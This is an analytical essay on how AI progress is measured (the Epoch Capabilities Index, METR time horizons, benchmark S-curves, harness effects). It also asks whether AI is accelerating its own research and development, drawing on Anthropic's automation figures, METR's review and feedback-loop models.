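The time horizons on METR's chart rise from about 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, according to the website Globaïa. METR marks measurements above 16 hours as less reliable, and it says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it lacks the capacity to test every release and may skip some. Time horizons are good evidence that progress sped up in 2024, but because of these limits they can't show whether it sped up again in late 2026.

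### The same progress in different units

When the index was launched, a gain of five ECI points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon, according to Epoch AI. The table below assumes that this relationship always holds. It also assumes a gain of 15 points a year, or three doublings, starting from a model with an ECI of 150 and a horizon of two hours.

| Year | ECI | Points gained | Horizon | Hours gained |
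|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 150 | | 2 hours | |
| 1 | 165 | 15 | 16 hours | 14 |
| 2 | 180 | 15 | 128 hours | 112 |
| 3 | 195 | 15 | 1,024 hours | 896 |

Progress across the same imaginary models can correctly be described as steady or accelerating, depending on the measure. The index rises in a straight line, while each year's gain in hours grows eightfold.

Changes in the number of points the ECI gains per year are meaningful, but percentage changes in the index are not, because they depend on the values Epoch AI chose for its two reference models. The index rises by 10% in the first year, 9.1% in the second and 8.3% in the third, which looks like a slowdown. If Epoch AI had set the reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the first year's rise would have been 30%.

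METR's time horizon and ECI correspond only loosely. On METR's older tasks, the horizon about doubled between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, from 19 to 39 minutes, while ECI rose by 12 points. Between o1 and GPT-5, the horizon grew 3.5-fold while ECI rose by eight points. Claude Opus 4.5 has almost the same ECI as GPT-5 but about twice the horizon. The two measures partly reflect different skills, so converting one into the other gives only a rough idea of the trend.

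Progress can also be measured by cost. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's results on a test of professional work. GPT-6.2 Astra scored a modest 5.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which came out two and a half months earlier, but did so at less than a third of the cost.

Some users care only whether a model is good enough. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores. The number of models meeting that standard would have stayed at zero while the ECI rose by about 40 points.

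### Why benchmark scores rise in an S-curve

The ECI formula also explains why scores on a single benchmark can seem to rise suddenly and then level off. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a model whose ECI is 20 points below the benchmark's difficulty should score about 1.5%. Raising its ECI in steps of ten points takes the score to 11%, 50%, 89% and 98.5%. The first and last steps add about 9.5 percentage points each, and the middle two add 39 each.

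At 14 ECI points a year, models would take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on such a benchmark, and two and a half years on one with WeirdML's gentler slope.

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, shows how quickly this can happen. When the benchmark launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 98% for the model of that name, released in September 2026. However, the two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch AI replaced the original 50 with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Some of the rise may come from the corrections, since a right answer to a faulty problem could have been marked wrong.

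ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the ARC-AGI series, puts models in unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules they must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded best scores of 0.5% in March 2026, 30.2% in July and 62.7% in early September. The best score rose about 30 percentage points in the first four months and 32 in the next six weeks, so the monthly gain roughly tripled.

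The acceleration disappears if the score is treated as a chance of success and converted to odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from 0.005 to 0.43 and then to 1.68, or about 3.1-fold a month in the first period and 2.8-fold a month in the second. Three scores are too few to establish a trend, and small errors in a score close to zero change the odds a great deal. But the example shows that scores on an S-curve can jump dramatically while the underlying rate of improvement stays about the same.

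Scores also depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness but 62.7% with the neutral one. The programmer Simon Willison explains that the first harness keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. Customers may reasonably care more about the higher score, since they can use such software too. But a trend should compare only the 62.7% with earlier results, because the additional 37 points didn't come from a better model.

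### What a straight line can show

The straight line on the ECI doesn't rule out compounding, because the scale is closely related to a logarithm. A steady gain in points means steady percentage growth in the odds of success on a benchmark. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, each extra point multiplies the odds by about 1.23, wherever the model starts, so at 14 points a year the odds grow about 19-fold annually.

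The line doesn't prove compounding either. Epoch AI uses this formula because it works well for exams, and a different formula could make the line curve up or down. Even if the odds are the right thing to measure, rising spending on computing power could explain their growth.

A sudden change of pace is easier to interpret because it appears in every unit. If five points correspond to one doubling, an increase from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year is an increase from 1.7 to 3.1 doublings a year. The rate rises by about 85% in both units, and at the moment of the break it would rise by the same percentage in minutes or in odds. The claim that progress sped up in 2024 therefore depends much less on the choice of scale than the claim that it has been steady since.

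Epoch AI also found a break in METR's time horizons, but it came in October 2024 and the speed-up was only 40%. The two breaks should match if the index and the time horizons measure the same ability. Both estimates rest on few models, though, so noise could explain the mismatch.

### One step or a continuing acceleration?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves to distinguish a single change of pace from a continuing acceleration. The curves ranged from a single straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. The researchers fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. They ran this test on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index based on WeirdML.

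Fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to all earlier models gave the best predictions overall for every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast.

In the September 2026 data, the gap between the lines was 4.7 ECI points when o1-mini came out, or about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of 6 points a year. The line for reasoning models then rises at 14 points a year. The best fit is therefore a jump and a lasting change of rate, without further acceleration.

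The cause is less clear than the names of the lines suggest. Over the same few months, developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning and to let models calculate for longer. The faster rate might not last if it comes from a new kind of spending. A company can increase its spending on reinforcement learning fifty-fold by raising it from 1% to 50% of its training budget, but after that it can at most double it unless the budget grows.

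The change may also be narrower than the index suggests. The measures that sped up are largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, indicating no speedup. That benchmark gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. But the WeirdML data include only about a year of models from before the change, so a speedup could easily go undetected.

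Epoch AI couldn't rule out every curve that keeps bending upward, since several predicted almost as well on individual measures. A slow acceleration would be very hard to see. If the yearly gain rose by 10%, from 14 points to 15.4, the record after two years would be only 1.4 points above the straight line. By comparison, Epoch AI's 90% interval for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 is about 10 points wide, from 166.2 to 176.4.

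The newest claim of a further speed-up is about one company, Anthropic. Globaïa reports that METR assessed the company in November 2026 and estimated that its pace of progress had about doubled. The benchmark evidence uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI and includes unreleased models, so outsiders can't reproduce it from public scores.

If AI progress doubled in speed across the whole industry, the change would take months to show up on the public index. If the record had begun to rise twice as fast in June 2026, it would have reached about 169 by early September, compared with 165 at the old rate. GPT-6 Astra scored 167, halfway between the two.

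## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

According to *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, a report in the Argentine newspaper Diario Popular, METR attributes most of the rough doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to the company's use of its own AI in research. If METR is right, AI is already speeding up its own development, at least at one company. The debate over whether progress will then keep accelerating is much older.

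### From Good to "recursive self-improvement"

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument that AI could speed up its own development. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Cunningham and colleagues think it might not, because progress could slow down even if each machine can design a better one. The next improvement may be harder to find, or the machine may have to wait for something it can't speed up, such as an experiment.

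Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI). People now use it to mean different things, as Cunningham and a co-author explain in a note for METR. Elon Musk and the researcher Andrej Karpathy use it for any feedback in which AI models help make better models. The researcher Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it to mean an AI system that designs and builds its successor without people.

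By the loosest definition, recursive self-improvement (RSI) is years old, and even hammers qualify, since blacksmiths use them to make more hammers. Anthropic says it has not yet reached RSI by the strictest definition. How much AI speeds up its own development matters more than whether people are still involved. A company could automate all its research and go no faster if the AI did the job only as well as the people it replaced and cost as much. It could also speed up a great deal with people still in charge. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises an Anthropic risk report from February 2026 for overlooking large speed-ups that come before full automation.

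### How much of the work AI does

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Such a change can save much less time than these figures suggest. Suppose an engineer used to spend two days of a five-day week writing code. If Claude now writes all that code instantly, the other three days of work remain, so the engineer can get at most 1.67 times as much done (5 ÷ 3). Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

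Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, which covers research as well as code. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at level 4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

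Anthropic calculated the 26% figure from its own Slack messages and other internal records. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls it the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is good evidence that AI can do the work, but it would still be 26% if supervisors spent all the time they saved on checking that work.

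OpenAI's figures show a similar rise in use. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from the company in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents climbs from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. He guesses that the steepest part, in late July, began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra. A more expensive model would raise spending even if researchers gave it no more work. OpenAI also reported that the share of its research compute going to coding agents grew 100-fold in the six months to July, which means the share was 1% or less at the start.

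### What the staff produce

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. A study by two Anthropic economists and two outside researchers found that the company's engineers were saving changes to the code about five times as often as six months earlier, as reported in NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Neither figure measures progress, because people write more code when it takes less effort. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

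Asking people directly gives lower numbers. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with its Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. METR's survey of technical workers gave 1.4 to 2 times. In informal Slack polls at Anthropic in October, some employees estimated speed-ups as high as 12 times.

METR's 2025 trial is a reason to distrust all of these. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Today's tools are far better than those of early 2025, so AI probably no longer slows programmers down, but they may still misjudge how much it helps. When METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, some programmers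 no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. If programmers leave the tasks on which AI helps most out of a trial, it will underestimate the benefit.

Models are easier to compare on tests with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved one of 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a real-world gain, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

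Claude's judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and showed various models only the work up to that point. Another Claude then judged whether the model or the researcher had proposed the better next step. It preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. This test favoured the models because it used only moments at which the researcher had made a mistake. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

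In the most ambitious test, Anthropic had Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

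### METR's look inside Anthropic

None of this shows whether the next model arrives sooner. METR tried to measure this directly, working with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It saw data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, the company was progressing 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025.

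METR concluded that faster growth in compute doesn't explain the change, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. On its central figure, AI alone would have raised the pace about 1.7-fold. Hiring probably doesn't explain the speed-up either. Anthropic's headcount tripled in a year, according to NDTV, but it had already been growing two- to threefold a year.

This is the best evidence so far that AI speeds up AI research, but outsiders can't check much of it. Anthropic could censor confidential information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR therefore asks readers to trust its judgement more than usual. It also notes that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace were 25% faster than the one METR used for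 comparison, the speed-up would shrink from 1.9 to about 1.5.

The result is also close to the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is a doubling of the speed of progress because of AI. The interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it doesn't establish whether that threshold has been met. Even if a company's pace has doubled, it may stay at the new speed rather than keep accelerating.

### A condition with three terms

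Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the feedback must be for the pace to keep rising while the number of people and chips stays fixed. They start from the growth equation that Charles Jones proposed for ideas and add AI to the researchers. Better methods then produce more capable models, which add to research effort, which finds better methods. The loop sustains an acceleration if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

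They multiply because each response acts on the result of the one before, as in a chain of gears.

The return to research is the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency that 1% more research effort eventually brings. When efficiency has grown steadily for years, the return equals its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1.

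Nobody has properly measured how much more research a company gets done, with the same people and chips, when its AI improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

The estimate of how much capability rises with efficiency comes from comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute. Multiplying compute by e (about 2.72) adds roughly 6.5 points, so doubling it adds about 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the methods' efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute. Using a different scale for capability wouldn't change the answer. If each point were half as big, doubling efficiency would add nine points, but each point would add only about half as much research.

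The known terms are 1 and 6.5, so the unknown one must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. Each ECI point must therefore raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no clear benefit at the start and a fourfold gain at the end, based on Anthropic's staff poll. That is about 9% per point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). Multiplying the three terms gives 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or just under 0.6.

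Suppose researchers double the efficiency of their methods. The new model gains 4.5 points and raises research effort by a factor of about 1.48 (1.09⁴·⁵). But with a return of 1, the next doubling requires twice as much effort as the last, so it takes about 35% longer (2 ÷ 1.48 ≈ 1.35). Without help from AI, it would take twice as long. The feedback offsets much of the slowdown, but progress still slows if the number of researchers and chips stays fixed.

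### How much weight the 0.6 can bear

Cunningham and colleagues call this a very rough calculation. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and argue that the loop falls short even if the gain is that large. Their argument depends on the return to research being close to 1. Estimates of the yearly efficiency gain range from about 2.5-fold, for the main training runs of leading models, to Epoch AI's guess of tenfold for everything including post-training. If research inputs triple each year, these estimates imply returns of about 0.8 and 2.1.

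The gain in research effort is also uncertain. Staff may have become only twice as productive, the top of the range in METR's survey. Or they may be four times as productive, but their labour is only part of what research requires. By one estimate, pay is about a third of the cost of developing a model, and most of the rest goes on chips. If research effort responds to labour in that proportion, making labour four times as productive raises effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). The table gives the product of the three terms for each case, keeping the 16 points and the value of 6.5.

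| Yearly gain in efficiency | Research effort up 4-fold | Up 2-fold | Up 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3-fold | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Only the most generous combination exceeds one. METR's study points towards the lower values. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's best public ECI score rose by about 12.5 points. If AI raised the company's pace 1.7-fold over roughly that period, each point added about 4%, less than half the estimate from the staff poll. This comparison is also crude, because pace isn't the same as effort and Anthropic's unreleased models may have improved more.

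But an average can hide a rising trend. If the benefit of an extra point climbed steadily from nothing to 18% over the 16 points, it would still average 9%, and the last few points would already be above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think this benefit is rising, because the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 gave researchers almost no practical help, while the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 gave them a lot. They also cite the surveys, in which reported gains keep growing, and OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute for coding agents, since a company wouldn't divert chips to agents that weren't useful.

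That increase also raises research effort, because compute spent on agents counts as effort. Effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year. If it is, and efficiency gains have not sped up to match, the return to research has fallen below 1.

### Adding money to the loop

The calculation leaves out the extra chips that a company buys when better models bring in more money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. In its model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors leads to a singularity, where the model's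 output goes to infinity, within six years.

Nobody expects infinite output, so the simulation is best read as showing that modest automation outside software might be enough. But its starting assumption is a big one, because on Anthropic's index the share of research and development that AI does with no human involvement is still zero.

Cunningham and colleagues use the same framework to add money to their condition for sustained acceleration, and the strengths of the loops add up. If the core loop has a strength of 0.6, the loops through revenue, chips and data need to supply only another 0.4 to reach the required total of 1. Estimating the strength of these other loops would take five more numbers, including how much extra income a company earns from a more capable model, for which there is little direct evidence. So a core loop strength of 0.6 doesn't rule out sustained acceleration,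 although an acceleration that depends on new data centres might take years to show.

### Do experiments hold AI back?

Companies spend most of their research compute on experiments. Suppose testing one idea takes 1,000 chip-hours, and a laboratory has enough chips to test 100 ideas a month. AI agents that propose 1,000 ideas a month instead of 100 won't increase the number of tests. They can help only by picking better ideas, finding ways to test them with less compute, or making the chips do more per hour.

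Whether AI can speed up its own development therefore depends heavily on how far clever researchers can make up for scarce chips. A shortage of chips would matter less if laboratories readily replaced chips with people when chips became expensive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this in 2025, using changes in the price of chips relative to researchers, but their findings were inconclusive.

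Chips could also limit the loop because most past gains in efficiency seem to grow with training compute. An AI system might therefore invent excellent methods that don't help until somebody builds a much larger data centre. Cunningham and colleagues raise this objection, but they also suggest that developers may have found methods that suit huge training runs because those were the runs they were planning. If chips became scarce, or if people told an AI system to improve itself on a fixed number of them, researchers might look for methods that work in small runs, as university laboratories already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

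Davidson and colleagues answer more generally that bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances fast enough. Amdahl's law illustrates the reasoning. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, the remaining 10% limits the speed-up to tenfold. At 99%, the limit rises to 100-fold. A bottleneck therefore caps progress only until AI can take over the task behind it, but it isn't obvious that AI can do this when the bottleneck is waiting for an experiment to finish.

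### Ten thousand similar workers

Lambert makes the fullest case against a runaway loop in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He agrees that AI models are becoming central to AI research and that engineers are far more productive, but he expects the losses to grow too, keeping progress closer to linear than explosive.

Part of his argument is that people's attention is limited. A researcher can benefit from three or four agents working at once, and a few can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Anthropic's workplace study supports this. By August 2026, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, but the agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The share of AI sessions spent setting up and supervising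 AI rose from 10% to 22% in about six months. Anthropic reports that code review has become a bottleneck.

These delays might be temporary. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its website. If agents needed a person half as often, the same staff could direct roughly twice as many.

Lambert also worries that agents built on the same model tend to have the same ideas. Ten researchers who each find a random 20% of the possible improvements will together find about 89% of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), whereas ten copies of one researcher who all find the same 20% will together find only 20%.

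METR's work on NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, fits this pattern. Each 1% cut in training time costs roughly $2,500 when humans do the work. AI agents found their first improvements for much less money, but stalled after spending a few thousand dollars. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it helps explain the 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's test. Claude started that test with code that nobody had tried hard to optimise, whereas NanoGPT's contributors had already found the easy improvements.

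Lambert also doubts that AI is good at the work that matters most. Agents are good at improving a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in a model that people want to use. Software that would design neural networks automatically caused great excitement during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job.

Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. It says that inventions like the Transformer come years apart, and that in between, researchers scale up a system, see what breaks and fix it, which is work Claude does well. Anthropic argues that progress would therefore compound even if Claude never learned to choose good problems, because each person could steer much more work. This argument supports a large speed-up better than compounding. If people must still choose the problems, and can choose only so many a week,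 Amdahl's law again limits the speed-up.

### Spurts that end

Even a loop that passes the threshold can fall back below it. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Halving the compute that process uses cuts the total from 100 to 75, and further halvings cut it to 62.5 and then about 56. The total can never fall below the 50 units used by the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary speedup like this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, such as making chip software faster. But software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

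Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes the same limit with a number like the one epidemiologists use for infections. An epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. In his model, an improvement sets off further growth when

R = (share of gains that survive development × boost to research) ÷ rise in difficulty

is greater than one. Suppose an advance could make research 20% more productive, only half of that benefit gets through review and testing into the next model, and the next advance is 15% harder. Then R is 0.10 ÷ 0.15, or about 0.67, and the effect dies away. If the company streamlined its reviews so that 80% got through, R would be 0.16 ÷ 0.15, or about 1.07. The loop would have crossed the threshold without any improvement in the AI. All those agents waiting for an answer may therefore matter a great deal.

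In one version of the model, the rise in difficulty isn't constant but doubles by the time a field is halfway to the limit of its current approach. If a loop's R starts at 1.5, it then falls below one a third of the way to the limit, unless someone finds a new approach that moves the limit. Burtsev also shows that more chips or staff can speed up progress without changing R, and that however large those inputs are, an improvement's effect can multiply by at most R in each development cycle. With an R of 1.5 and six months between models, the effect could grow at most 1.5-fold every six months.

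Improvements can also spread between companies. Suppose each advance at either of two companies led to 0.6 of a further advance there and, through published papers and departing employees, 0.5 at the other. Neither company's loop would sustain itself alone, but the combined loop would, because each advance would lead to 1.1 more across the two companies. Secrecy would weaken this effect, and measurements inside a single company, like METR's at Anthropic, would miss it.

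### Faster in months, harder in work

Improvements can come faster even if the loop hasn't passed the threshold. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, counts a system as recursively self-improving only if each successor can make a comparable improvement with less work than the system before it. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of agents' work and the next takes 2,000. If the company runs 10 agents for the first and 40 for the second, the time falls from 100 hours to 50 even though the work has doubled.

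Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August 2026. The company could be speeding up because each model is better at research, because it runs far more copies, or both. It can run more copies only while it has spare chips.

Cunningham and colleagues can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, and say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming. In August 2025 experts gave a median chance of 20% that effective compute, which combines chips and better methods, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. A group of forecasters with strong track records gave it 8%. Both forecasts came before most of the measurements described here, and a tripling is the top of METR's range for Anthropic alone.

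Better evidence would have to come from the companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking measures such as the share of AI research spending that goes on capital instead of people, since benchmarks may not reflect what AI does in real laboratories. To help measure the missing term, Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises productivity. A company could randomly assign research tasks to staff using either of two models one ECI point apart, then see whether the better one saves enough time. If task times typically vary by a factor of two or three, reliably detecting a 15% difference would take about 800 tasks per model. A company with 30,000 agents could manage that easily, but the trial would measure only the labour in research, not the wait for chips.
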